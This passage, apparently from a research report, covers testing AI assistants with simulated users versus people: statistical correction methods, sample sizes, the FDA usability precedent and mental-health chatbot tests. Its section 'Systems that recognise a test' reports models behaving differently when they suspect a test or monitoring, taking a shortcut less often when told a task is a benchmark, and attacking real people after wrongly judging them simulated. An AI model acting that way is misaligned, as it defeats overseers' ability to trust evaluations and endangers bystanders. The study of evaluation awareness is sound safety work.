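where σ_E is the standard deviation of the errors. For unrelated assistants whose true rates and simulator errors both have a standard deviation of 10 points, ρ is 0.71. For versions of one assistant, the standard deviation might be 3 points for the true rates and 5 for the errors. The simulator's errors are then half as large, but ρ falls to 0.51 because the versions are so similar.

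The calculation also assumes that the developer chooses from a fixed set of versions. In practice, developers read the failed conversations, revise the system and test it again, which can lower ρ with each round. For example, an assistant might start asking for the customer's name, postcode, order number and reason for the return in a single message. Simulated customers who volunteer everything would do well with it, but people who reply in three words might not. After enough rounds, the remaining differences in score may depend more on how the simulator behaves than on how people do. Automated training against the simulator can repeat this process thousands of times.

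Developers could instead tune with one simulator and keep another for the final test. According to Zhou and colleagues, agreement between several simulators makes it less likely that a result depends on one model or prompt, but it can't replace a check with people. If the two simulators' errors have the same spread and a correlation of 0.8, the second simulator will reproduce 4.4 of the 5.5 false points in the example. The measured gain will be 9.6 points, which will seem to confirm the original 10.7. A high correlation is plausible because Mehri and colleagues found that many language models behave alike as users, although they compared behaviour, not success rates.

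The same problem affects researchers who build simulators. Zhou and colleagues advise them to improve a simulator with one set of human conversations and evaluate it with a separate set, and for this reason kept their own participants' conversations out of training.

### Outcomes that only users can show

After a lesson with a maths tutor, a pupil should be able to solve similar problems alone. A simulated pupil can write "Now I get it", but the model playing the pupil could probably solve the problem before the lesson, and there is no real pupil to test a week later.

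People also say they understand when they don't. The difference is that a developer can check what they say against what they do:

| Outcome | A check with people |
|---|---|
| Understanding | Close the chat and ask the person to act on the advice |
| Learning | Set a new problem a week later, without the tutor |
| Trust | Include a few harmless mistakes and see whether the person accepts them |
| Dependence | Withdraw the assistant for a while and see how the person manages |

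In the medical study by Bean and colleagues, participants often failed to name a relevant condition that had come up in the conversation. The trial by Fang and colleagues measured loneliness over four weeks. With a simulated user, either check would only produce more text from the model that simulates the user.

However, a simulator doesn't need to have a state of mind to predict one. With enough data, it might learn to predict from a conversation whether a real pupil would pass next week's test.

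Simulation might therefore be able to measure such outcomes, but it would need data linking conversations to what people later knew or did, and only people can supply that. HumanLM learned from people's written replies, not from what they did afterwards. Weather forecasters can also correct their forecasts, because they find out the next day whether it rained. A developer who never tests with people gets no such correction, and a new assistant may affect users in ways the old data doesn't cover.

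### Systems that recognise a test

At Orange and Google, trained classifiers could distinguish simulated conversations from real ones almost perfectly. A capable assistant might use the same clues to recognize that it is being tested and behave differently than it would with a customer.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in these tests, several of the properties that help developers monitor AI systems are weakening. AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are being monitored, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

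A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily act differently. Anthropic examined the internal activity of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 during behavioural audits and found signs in 43% of the conversations that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

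Two other experiments measured a change in behaviour and got different results. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models on a task with a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut 34% of the time, but this fell to 7% when an added line described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment with one task, and its author calls the results very tentative.

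*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) studied agents that came across warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six models handled these situations worse in tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Describing what the test measured substantially raised its success rate if the description was correct and substantially lowered it if the description was wrong. A test can therefore make a system look either better or worse than it is.

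These experiments were about safety, and an assistant may have little reason to treat a simulated refund request differently from a real one. Anthropic also asks its Claude models, in their constitution, to behave consistently whether or not they think they are in a test. If a model did so, recognising a simulated customer wouldn't change its behaviour. But the difference between Fable 5.1 and 5.2 suggests that a developer can't assume the next version will behave consistently just because the last one did.

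There is little evidence on whether messages from real users would make a system less likely to suspect a test. Real messages would remove the clues in a simulated customer's writing, but an invented shop with a small database might still look artificial. Researchers could measure the effect by running an experiment like the one by Zhou and colleagues, with people and simulated customers on the same tasks, and also recording how often the system suspected a test.

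Involving real people doesn't guarantee that a model will treat them as real. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues later replayed the situation in a simulated environment (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

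A model's awareness of being tested is therefore a better reason to observe real use than to pay crowdworkers to play customers. OpenAI already combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and deployment (*How we measure alignment*, OpenAI, 2026). Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought the situation was simulated, but a good result is weaker evidence if the model may have behaved well because it suspected a test.

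### The case for leaving people out

Shopify's researchers come closest to arguing that simulated users should replace more human studies. In their first paper, they call simulated shoppers reliable predictors of A/B test results. The best argument for wider replacement is that human studies before a release are also imperfect substitutes for real use, and a good simulator might be a better one.

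Most human studies rely on whoever is available. Outside the United States, Seshadri and colleagues could recruit only people aged 18 to 34. In Nigeria, where their usual recruitment website had limited availability, they used snowball sampling, in which participants recruit people they know. Most participants in studies like this also act out a written role and have nothing of their own at stake.

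Small human studies are also imprecise. If about half of all conversations succeed and 50 people try each of two versions, the difference between the versions has a standard error of 10 percentage points. Suppose a simulator overstates the success rates of both versions, but the two overstatements typically differ by only 3 points. With enough simulated conversations, it would usually come closer to the true difference than the human study. The simulator can also repeat the test for every update, while a second human study would involve different people, or the same people with more practice.

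Testing with people can also harm them. A developer should not have suicidal people talk to an untested chatbot to see how it responds. Mythos 5's attack shows that a test can also endanger people who aren't taking part. And if a small company can't afford a human study for each release, requiring one may lead it to skip testing altogether.

These are strong reasons to use simulation before involving people, but most of them don't justify leaving people out. A developer can calculate the 10-point standard error and reduce it with more participants. The simulator's 3-point error is known only if someone has compared its results with people's, and it may differ for the next version. Simulators aren't perfectly repeatable either. Seshadri and colleagues considered using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models in the original τ-bench study, but Anthropic had already retired it.

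Skipping a human test doesn't protect people from a faulty system if it is still released, because customers will encounter the faults instead, probably in greater numbers and with less supervision. Some situations, such as a user in crisis, may have no acceptable human test before release. The first evidence from people then has to come from real use, with close monitoring and a way to intervene.

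The argument for replacing human studies with simulated users is most convincing when mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. A developer of a film recommender could reasonably go straight from simulation to a small release. But that release is also a test with real people, and it is useful as a test only if the developer measures what happens and is ready to withdraw the new version.

### The precedent in medical devices

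Medical device manufacturers have long used separate tests to improve a design and to confirm that it works. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates these devices, describes both kinds in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016). Formative evaluations during development find weaknesses in the design. Human factors validation at the end of development shows whether the intended users can operate the device without serious errors.

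The difference affects who takes part and what they do:

| | Formative evaluation | Final validation |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Mock-ups and prototypes | Final design |
| Participants | Can include company employees | Represent the intended users |
| Tasks | Whatever the developer needs to explore | Every task where an error could cause serious harm |
| Thinking aloud | Allowed | Not allowed, because it changes how people use the device |

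The FDA's term "simulated-use testing" can be misleading here because only the conditions are simulated. Real people use the device, for example on a manikin instead of a patient.

The FDA's reasons apply to AI systems too. It warns that formative evaluation can miss problems if participants are "unrealistically well trained, capable, or careful", as many simulated customers are. It expects validation to detect errors that users don't notice, so asking people whether they succeeded isn't enough.

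The FDA says that if a manufacturer skips formative evaluation and then discovers design flaws during validation, the validation test essentially becomes a formative evaluation. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot developer who revises the system after its final test. The test results informed the revision, so that test can't also serve as an independent check of the new version.

These principles are still current. FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026) replaced the 2016 version in August. According to the consultancy Research Collective, the revision updated definitions and moved advice on documentation but didn't change the central process. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) confirms that the FDA still expects validation with representative users from each distinct user population. The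 2016 version suggested at least 15 people from each.

A developer who updates an assistant every week might object that it can't run a validation study each time. The FDA doesn't ask manufacturers to submit new validation results for every change either. At a town hall event, FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), its staff explained how the evidence a manufacturer submits should depend on the change:

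- If better software detects more lesions but the user interface, users and uses stay the same, a short justification is enough.
- If an implanted drug pump gets a larger reservoir but doctors programme it as before, the manufacturer should give a detailed reason for not submitting new validation.
- If the pump's programming screen becomes a touchscreen with new menus, the manufacturer should submit a new validation study, because the change affects tasks where errors could cause serious harm.

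The FDA precedent has limits. The guidance isn't legally binding, and its validation tests are meant to find dangerous errors and their causes, whereas chatbot developers often want to estimate a success rate or compare two versions. The three categories also determine what a manufacturer submits to the FDA, not the standard of testing it should follow internally.

The lesion example is also harder to apply to a chatbot. The detection software can improve while its screen stays the same, but a chatbot's interface consists largely of what it writes. Replacing the language model can therefore change which questions the chatbot asks, how confident it sounds and what users do next.

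## Combining simulated and human results in one estimate

A developer who tests a new version with people can still use the simulated results. Prediction-powered inference treats each simulated result as a prediction of what a person would have achieved. It measures the predictions' average error in the sessions that people also did, then subtracts that error from the simulated average. This corrects for the simulator's error on the new version, whereas subtracting e(A) corrects for its error on the old one. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) propose the same arrangement for social science in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, with people as the gold standard.

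### Correcting the simulated average

Suppose a developer has 2,200 tasks typical of what customers ask for. It randomly picks 200 and has a different person do each one. It also has simulated users do all 2,200.

| | Success with people | Success with simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| 200 shared tasks | 62% | 76% |
| 2,000 other tasks | – | 75% |

On the shared tasks, the simulated rate is 14 points too high. Subtracting 14 points from the 75% gives an estimate of 61% for people. If Y is a person's result on a task (1 for success, 0 for failure) and f is the simulated result on the same task, then

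estimate = average of f over the N other tasks + average of (Y − f) over the n shared tasks

The human results alone gave 62%, so the simulated sessions moved the estimate by only one point. The estimate moved because simulated users found the shared tasks slightly easier than the rest, which suggests that people happened to get slightly easy tasks. The simulated sessions only adjust the estimate for this kind of luck.

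*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) explains why a poor simulator doesn't bias the result. The simulated average has expected value E[f] and the correction has expected value E[Y] − E[f], so they add up to E[Y], the true success rate with people, whatever E[f] is. If the simulator overstated every success rate by another 10 points, the simulated average would rise by 10 points and the correction would fall by 10. Replacing the simulator's predictions with coin flips would make the estimate noisier, but it would still be right on average.

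### What the sampling has to guarantee

The errors cancel only if the simulator's expected result is the same on the shared tasks as on the others. The developer therefore has to choose the shared tasks at random and use the same assistant, simulator and instructions throughout. SimulatorArena's hindsight profiles would break this condition because they exist only for sessions people have already had.

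The developer also can't tune the simulator on the same human results used for the correction, because the simulator would fit those 200 sessions unusually well and its measured error would be too small. One solution is to split the human sessions into parts and predict each part with a simulator tuned only on the others.

Choosing tasks at random doesn't make the participants representative. Wei and Zhu warn that the method can't correct for groups missing from the human sample. If the sample consists of 200 crowdworkers, the method estimates the system's success rate with crowdworkers.

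The standard error also has to account for sessions that come from the same person. If each person does five tasks, the 200 sessions come from only 40 people, and someone who writes unclearly may fail all five. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for such groups of related sessions. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes another problem, which arises when earlier results determine which systems people compare next. Most versions of the method used in AI evaluation assume that this doesn't happen, so a developer would have to modify them before using them on such data.

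### How many people the simulated sessions save

Simulated results bring their own noise, so using them at full strength can make the estimate less precise than the human results alone. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by giving them a weight, λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (simulated average on other tasks − simulated average on shared tasks)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the simulator. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that the estimate stays unbiased for any λ, as long as the developer chooses it without using the human results.

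Let σ and σ_f be the standard deviations of single human and simulated results, and ρ the correlation between the two results on the same task. The best weight is

λ = ρ × (σ/σ_f) × N/(n + N)

and the variance of the estimate is then

σ²/n × (1 − ρ²N/(n + N))

The human results alone give a variance of σ²/n, and adding the simulated results multiplies it by the part in brackets. With n = 200, N = 2,000 and ρ = 0.5, that factor is 1 − 0.25 × 2,000/2,200, or about 0.773. The combined estimate is as precise as one from 200/0.773 ≈ 259 people without simulated results. If the true success rate is about 60%, the 95% margin of error falls from 6.8 points to 6.0.

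If the weight λ were set to 1 and the human and simulated results were equally variable, the same data would give an estimate only as precise as one from 182 people, fewer than actually took part.

More simulated sessions soon stop helping. Even an unlimited number would raise the 259 only to 267, because the limit depends on ρ. For very large N, the human sample is worth 1/(1 − ρ²) times its actual size:

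| Correlation ρ | Multiplier | People needed to match 200 without a simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 182 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 150 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 102 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 38 |

Simulated sessions save money only if they cost less in total than the human sessions they replace. In the worked example, 2,200 simulated sessions replace 59 people. If a human session cost $5, those people would cost $295, so each simulated session would have to cost less than about 13 cents, including the cost of running the assistant. *mixedsubjects* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) provides free software that calculates how to divide an experiment's budget between people and model predictions.

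The formula also assumes that the developer knows the best weight. In practice, the developer has to estimate it from the human sessions, and the estimate is noisy when there are few sessions. *Regression for the Mean* (2024) shows that this noise can make the gain in precision smaller than expected, and small human studies need that gain most.

### Why agreement between averages isn't enough

In the variance formula, ρ measures agreement in individual sessions. Most studies of simulated users instead report agreement between group averages, which can be nearly perfect even when the saving is tiny.

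A simulator can have exactly the right success rates and still add little to a human study. For example, an assistant might succeed 80% of the time on half the tasks and 40% of the time on the other half, with both people and simulated users. Chance also affects each result, and it does so independently in the human and simulated sessions. The correlation between a single person's result on a task and the matching simulated result is therefore only 0.17. Adding simulated results to a study of 200 people would make the estimate at most as precise as one from 206 people.

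Predicting each task's result with the average of many simulator runs removes the random variation between runs. In this example, it raises ρ to 0.41, so the 200 people give as precise an estimate as 240 would without the simulator. No simulator given only the task could do better, because the remaining variation comes from the people.

Real comparisons also show higher correlations for groups of conversations than for single ones. SimulatorArena's best correlation in maths was 0.77 for groups and 0.36 for single conversations. At 0.36, adding simulated conversations would make 200 human conversations about as informative as 230. Even 230 is probably too high for a test of one assistant, because part of the correlation comes from differences between the nine assistants in the study.

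The gap was even wider in *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four chatbots and rank them, then had GPT-4o repeat the experiment as each person. The chatbots' overall popularity among simulated users correlated at 0.98 with their popularity among people. For individual rankings, the average Kendall's tau was only 0.11, while people's own ratings and rankings of the same conversations agreed at 0.57. Tau can't replace ρ in the variance formula, but agreement this weak gives little reason to expect a large saving.

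Survey researchers have published more of the relevant correlations. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues gave a language model each person's answers to over 500 questions and had it predict that person's answers in 19 new studies. Wei and Zhu predicted answers about health and opinions from facts such as age, education and income. In *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026), Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues used predictions in survey experiments and a marketing test.

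| Outcome | Individual correlation | Most that 200 people would be worth |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 164 outcomes (Peng and colleagues) | 0.20 | 208 |
| Self-rated health (Wei and Zhu) | 0.44 | 249 |
| Choice about organ donation (Arbour and colleagues) | 0.13 | 203 |
| Choice about green energy (Arbour and colleagues) | 0.37 | 232 |
| Website visit after a marketing email (Arbour and colleagues) | 0.105 | 202 |

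Self-rated health is an unusually predictable outcome. Across all 83 outcomes in Wei and Zhu's study, the best language-model predictions improved estimates by as much, on average, as adding less than 3% more respondents. Ordinary statistical models trained on earlier surveys did better, with average gains equivalent to 12.2% more respondents for health outcomes and 7.5% more for opinions. For self-rated health, these models needed roughly 1,000 past answers to match the language model. A developer with many past human sessions should therefore try predicting results from those before paying for simulated users. For a new product without such data, a simulator may be the best option available.

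These results come from surveys and marketing. Simulated users might do better in tests of AI agents, because tasks range from trivial to nearly impossible, and a simulator that captures these differences in difficulty would predict individual results fairly well. The experiment by Zhou and colleagues could be used to check this directly for customer service, since people and simulated customers did the same 165 tasks.

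### Predictions inside a live experiment

Arbour and colleagues argue that using predictions in an A/B test needs no new statistical method. The developer predicts each user's outcome and includes the prediction in an ordinary regression:

outcome = a + τ × version + β × prediction

Here version is 1 for the new version and 0 for the old one, and τ is the treatment effect. The regression uses the real outcomes to estimate β, which measures how strongly the predictions are related to those outcomes. If the new version happens to get more users who were likely to buy anyway, the regression uses β to remove that advantage from the estimate of τ.

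If the predictions are useless, β is close to zero and the estimate is almost the same as it would be without them. Arbour and colleagues call this a "do no harm" property. In large samples, the adjustment can't make the estimate less precise, and it reduces the variance by a fraction ρ². The adjusted estimate has a small bias, which disappears as the sample grows.

They compared this with riskier methods in two experiments on whether people choose differently when they have to opt in or opt out, each with 600 participants:

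| Method | Organ donation: effect | Change in variance | Green energy: effect | Change in variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 4.4 points | – | 24.7 points | – |
| Regression with predictions | 4.4 points | −2% | 24.7 points | −14% |
| Predictions at full weight | 7.2 points | +36% | 26.9 points | +8% |
| Predictions in place of missing answers | −27.8 points | −49% | −19.6 points | −13% |

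The last method compares each person's real answer with the model's prediction of how they would have answered in the other group. It got the direction of both effects wrong, yet it had the lowest variance for organ donation and almost the lowest for green energy. A researcher looking for the smallest margin of error might have chosen it.

The safe method added little precision in live tests. In an experiment with a new search ranking on a large online platform, language-model predictions reduced the variance by 1.3% in a sample of 5,000 users. Adjusting for each user's past purchases or other conversions, which many companies already do, reduced it by 15.5%. Using both reduced it by 16.4%, so adding the language model to the usual adjustment improved precision about as much as having 1% more users.

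Larger gains are possible. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) reports one setting in which the method improved precision as much as adding nearly 50% more participants would. A prediction would need a correlation of almost 0.58 with the outcome to achieve that by itself. But *Validating language models as study participants* (Jessica, 2025) examined the few existing demonstrations with human subjects and found that the gains reached only about 15%. Jessica points out that people's behaviour is often too noisy for any model to predict well.

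Hut and Masoero's calibration of simulated trials doesn't offer the same protection, because it uses real outcomes only from before the test.

### How many people a simulator is worth

Researchers have also asked how many people a simulator could stand in for by itself. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, compare its average squared error with that of a random sample. For a success rate p, a sample of r people has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/r. A simulator whose estimates are typically off by d is therefore worth

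r = p(1 − p)/d²

At a success rate of 60%, a simulator that is typically off by 10 percentage points gives an estimate as accurate as a study of 24 people, and one that is typically off by 5 points matches a study of 96. Running more simulated sessions doesn't change this, because the error comes from how the simulator differs from real users.

Bang and colleagues had 16 language models estimate how people answered 961 questions from older surveys. Each model's estimates were as informative as answers from between 6 and 23 respondents. For 250 questions from polls conducted after the models were trained, the range was 7 to 49. Peng and colleagues' simulated participants estimated averages about as accurately as a sample of ten people.

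If a simulator is as accurate as a study of r people, the best weighted average of its result and the result from n people is as accurate as a study of n + r people. The simulated result gets a weight of r/(n + r). With 200 people and a simulator as accurate as 23, the average is as accurate as a study of 223 people, which is more than prediction-powered inference achieves at the correlation of 0.20 that Peng and colleagues found. But averaging doesn't remove the simulator's bias, and it relies on the simulator being about as accurate as it was on similar questions in the past.

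If the simulator is actually 14 points too high, the combined estimate is on average 1.4 points too high with 200 people and 7.5 points too high with 20. The method could help most when the human sample is small, but that is also when an unusually bad simulation adds the most error. Such cases matter because the worst tenth of questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error.

Counting every simulated session as a person makes this problem worse. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, give an example in which 40% of people would answer yes but the model does so 60% of the time. After about 18 simulated answers, the confidence interval is too narrow to include the true value, and further answers only narrow it around the wrong one. They recommend using past questions with known human results to find how many simulated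 answers a developer can count before the interval excludes the true value too often.

Adding different models doesn't help much either. Together, the 16 models were worth 25 respondents, barely more than the best one alone. They would have been worth 207 if their errors had been unrelated. Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, found that six models shared 58% of their error variance on questions about public opinion in 12 countries. Using human results to measure the shared error in seven countries, then subtracting it in the other five, reduced the average error from 19.4 points to 12.9. Averaging more models can't replace those human results.

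Human results can also improve the model's predictions. When Bang and colleagues gave the best model the real results for half of a survey, the value of its estimates for the other half rose from 31 respondents to about 50. Interviewing people on every question was still better. With an average of 50 answers per question, asking 50 people everything and adding the model's estimates was worth 81 respondents, compared with 72 for asking 100 people half the questions and using their answers to help the model predict the rest.

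## Which tests to give to simulated users and which to people

Human sessions are the expensive part of a test programme, so developers have to decide where they are worth the money. Suppose a company has 20 candidate versions of a customer-service assistant and hopes to raise its success rate from 60% to 70%. It could divide the work like this:

| Stage | Who uses the assistant | What the company learns | Conversations | Cost |
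|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Simulated users | Which versions have faults or are clearly weak | 6,000 | $600 |
| Pilot | Recruited people | Whether the simulator detects a difference that exists for people | 158 | $840–$1,030 |
| Final study | Recruited people | Whether the finished version is better than the current one | 706 | $3,800–$4,600 |
| Limited release | Customers | Rare failures and small differences | 3,000 or more | Staff time |

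In Dou and colleagues' study, human conversations cost $5.33 each for maths tutoring and $6.50 for document writing. Conversations with their best simulated users cost $0.09 and $0.10, respectively.

### Finding faults and discarding weak versions

A simulated user doesn't have to be typical to reveal a fault. If the assistant refunds the same order twice, the developer needs to fix that, however oddly the simulated customer asked. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) takes this approach to mental health, using simulated users with a wide range of vulnerabilities and intentions. They are meant to stress-test chatbots, not to reproduce the full variety of real patients. A customer-service developer could likewise simulate customers who answer in two words, contradict themselves or refuse to give an order number. The number of faults found this way doesn't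 show how often real customers would encounter them.

Simulated users are also the obvious choice for repeating tests after every change. A run of 500 conversations costs about $50 and will usually detect a drop of 9 points in the success rate. Detecting a drop of 3 points takes about 4,200 conversations per version, at a cost of about $420 per version. The simulator has to stay the same across versions, because Seshadri and colleagues saw a 9-point difference when they changed only the model playing the customer. If that model is no longer available, the developer should rerun the old version of the assistant with the replacement model before testing the new version.

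Discarding weak versions early saves time and test participants as well as money. Six people who run large A/B tests in online retail told Lu and colleagues that a feature typically takes three months to over a year to get from idea to final decision, and that teams compete for the customers needed to test it.

The developer should discard only versions that are far behind the leader in simulation. Suppose the simulator's error varies between versions with a standard deviation of 5 points, and each version has 300 simulated conversations. If the developer knows nothing else about the versions, one that is 14 points behind the leader has about a 4% chance of being better with people. One that is 5 points behind has a 27% chance, so the developer should keep it.

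### Conversations that could harm people

Simulation is preferable to a human study when the test could hurt participants, such as people in crisis. VERA-MH, an open-source test from the mental-health company Spring Health, uses simulated users to assess how chatbots respond to suicide risk, and clinicians have checked its ratings.

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) describes that check. Clinicians wrote ten user profiles that varied in suicide risk, from none to immediate, and in how open the user was about it. Each of three language models played every profile with each of three chatbots, for a total of 90 conversations. Three clinicians then rated each conversation on five aspects of safety, such as whether the chatbot noticed possible risk, asked about it directly and guided the user to human help.

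The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77, and an LLM judge's agreement with their consensus was 0.81. Reaching that level took work, because the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) had found the judge more lenient than clinicians. The judge still misses some dangerous replies, recognising 77% to 85% of the cases that clinicians considered potentially very harmful, depending on the model used.

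In half of the test conversations, according to the judge, the chatbot dangerously failed to establish whether the user was suicidal or unsafe.

The evidence for the simulated users is weaker than the evidence for the ratings. Clinicians rated the realism of the simulated users' communication at an average of 2.9 out of 5. How openly the simulated users discussed their risk matched their instructions in only 36.5% of ratings. This is a serious weakness because a chatbot is most likely to miss people who only hint at suicidal thoughts. A developer can therefore use VERA-MH to reject a chatbot that responds dangerously, but a good score doesn't show that a chatbot is safe for people in crisis.

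Simulation also allows comparisons that would be impossible with people, because a real teenager can't have the same conversation twice. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 conversations with simulated teenagers. When a chatbot refused a request or set a limit, the researchers copied the conversation and continued it in different ways. In one version the teenager accepted the limit, and in another the teenager used emotional pressure to keep asking. Pressure raised failure rates by about 12 percentage points both for diagnosing mental health conditions and for helping with substance misuse.

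Telling the chatbots that the user was a teenager and instructing them how to respond reduced the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%, but they still failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of the cases where these came up. Mock and colleagues counted a failure if the chatbot failed a criterion in any version of a scenario, and some scenarios had many versions, so these percentages are not the chance that a single conversation goes wrong. Clinicians judged the simulated teenagers fairly realistic, but no teenagers checked them.

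Developers can check simulated patients in other ways without putting anyone at risk. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) had 15 simulated patients with alcohol use disorder fill in standard clinical questionnaires. This can show whether a simulated patient's answers fit its profile, but not whether it talks to a chatbot as a real patient would. *SimAI* (2026), which presents another simulator of psychiatric patients, warns that its safety findings depend on the simulator's validity.

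### A pilot to check the simulator

Before relying on a simulator to compare versions, a developer should check whether it can detect a difference that people experience. One way is to test the current assistant alongside a deliberately weakened one, as Meshi and colleagues did with clothing recommenders. The weakened assistant might forget details the customer has already given. If the two assistants succeed with 80% and 60% of people, 79 conversations with each assistant will usually be enough to show a difference.

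The developer then runs the same comparison with simulated users. If they do equally well with both assistants, the developer can't yet use the simulator to choose between versions. If the gap is close to 20 points, the developer can use the simulator to look for similarly large differences.

The pilot also shows what people do that simulated users don't. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* illustrates the risk of making such a check too small or informal. Clinicians who read a few early conversations found the simulated users highly realistic, but the later study of 90 conversations gave mixed results.

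### The size and price of the final study

Once the developer has chosen a version, it should stop changing the model, instructions and tools, and randomly assign people to the new version or the current one. If p₁ and p₂ are the expected success rates, the number of people needed per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a significant result if the difference is as large as expected. For a rise from 60% to 70%,

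n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 353

Smaller improvements quickly become expensive to detect:

| Rise in success rate | People per version | Cost for both versions |
|---|---|---|
| 60% to 80% | 79 | $840–$1,030 |
| 60% to 70% | 353 | $3,800–$4,600 |
| 60% to 65% | 1,467 | $15,600–$19,100 |
| 60% to 62% | 9,322 | $99,000–$121,000 |

Detecting a 10-point rise takes 706 conversations, which would cost about $70 with simulated users and $4,600 with people. A company with a large product can easily afford that human study, but few would pay $100,000 for one that detects a 2-point improvement. They can measure that in a live A/B test instead.

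The actual cost will probably be higher. Dou and colleagues spent around $10,000 to collect 909 conversations, or $11 for each one they kept. At that price, the study of a 10-point rise would cost about $7,800. It would cost more with participants who are hard to find, such as patients with a particular illness.

The formula also assumes a different person for each conversation. If each person does several tasks, the study needs more conversations. Adding simulated results to the estimate can reduce the number of people needed, but only slightly at the correlations researchers have found so far.

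Many updates are meant to make a system cheaper or faster, not better. The developer then has to show that the new version isn't much worse. If both versions really succeed 60% of the time, ruling out a drop of 10 percentage points takes about 377 people per version, and ruling out a drop of 5 points takes about 1,506. A study with 50 people per version might find "no significant difference", but its margin of error would be 19 points either way.

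When developers are still choosing between several versions or systems, Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing them broadly with simulated users, then having people do a smaller set of tasks. That set should cover every domain and include easier and harder tasks. Developers should then report whether the ranking and main conclusions stay the same. They should also report simulated behaviour, task outcomes and user ratings separately, because a simulator can be accurate on one and wrong on another.

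For example, a developer with three finalists might choose ten easy, ten moderate and ten hard tasks in each of two domains, retail and airline. If five people do each of the 60 tasks with each finalist, the study has 900 conversations and costs $4,800 to $5,850. The difference between two finalists would have a standard error of about 4 points. If they score 12 points apart, in the same order as in simulation, the study confirms their simulated ranking. If they score 3 points apart, the developer should report that the study couldn't determine their order.

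### Choosing the participants

The participants should include people from every group the product is for, especially the groups it is most likely to fail. Zhou and colleagues mention that users differ in language, background, expertise, patience and willingness to correct the system. Complaints and abandoned conversations can help a developer identify which groups the product is most likely to fail.

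The number of people needed from each group depends on whether the developer wants to find problems or measure a success rate. For device validation, the FDA suggests at least 15 people from each user population. With 15 people, there is a 79% chance that at least one will encounter a problem that affects one person in ten, but only a 14% chance for a problem that affects one in a hundred. Measuring a gap between groups takes far more people. To detect a difference as large as the 11 points that Seshadri and colleagues found between speakers of two American dialects, a developer would need about 306 people from each group.

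Few developers can afford to recruit a large sample from every group. A reasonable compromise is to recruit large samples from the groups with the most to lose and at least 15 people from each of the others.

Lu and colleagues suggest piloting designs with simulated users when the intended users are difficult or ethically sensitive to recruit, such as older adults and people with little digital experience. This could help a developer notice a confusing step early. But a developer with little human data from these groups also has little evidence that the simulator represents them, so a good simulated result is a weak reason not to recruit them.

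### Rare failures and the limited release

A study large enough to compare success rates can still miss a dangerous fault. If a serious failure occurs with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible:

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 conversations without a serious failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, an assistant that handles a million conversations a month would have about 10,000 serious failures. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the developer would need 30,000 conversations without a serious failure, which would cost $160,000 to $195,000 with recruited people. Simulating 30,000 conversations would cost about $3,000, but would show only that the rate is below one in 10,000 with simulated users.

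A limited release provides enough conversations to find rare failures, at little extra cost. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 conversations has a 26% chance of appearing in a study of 300 conversations and a 95% chance of appearing in the first 3,000 live ones. If monitoring catches only 80% of failures, the developer needs 3,750 conversations for a 95% chance of catching one.

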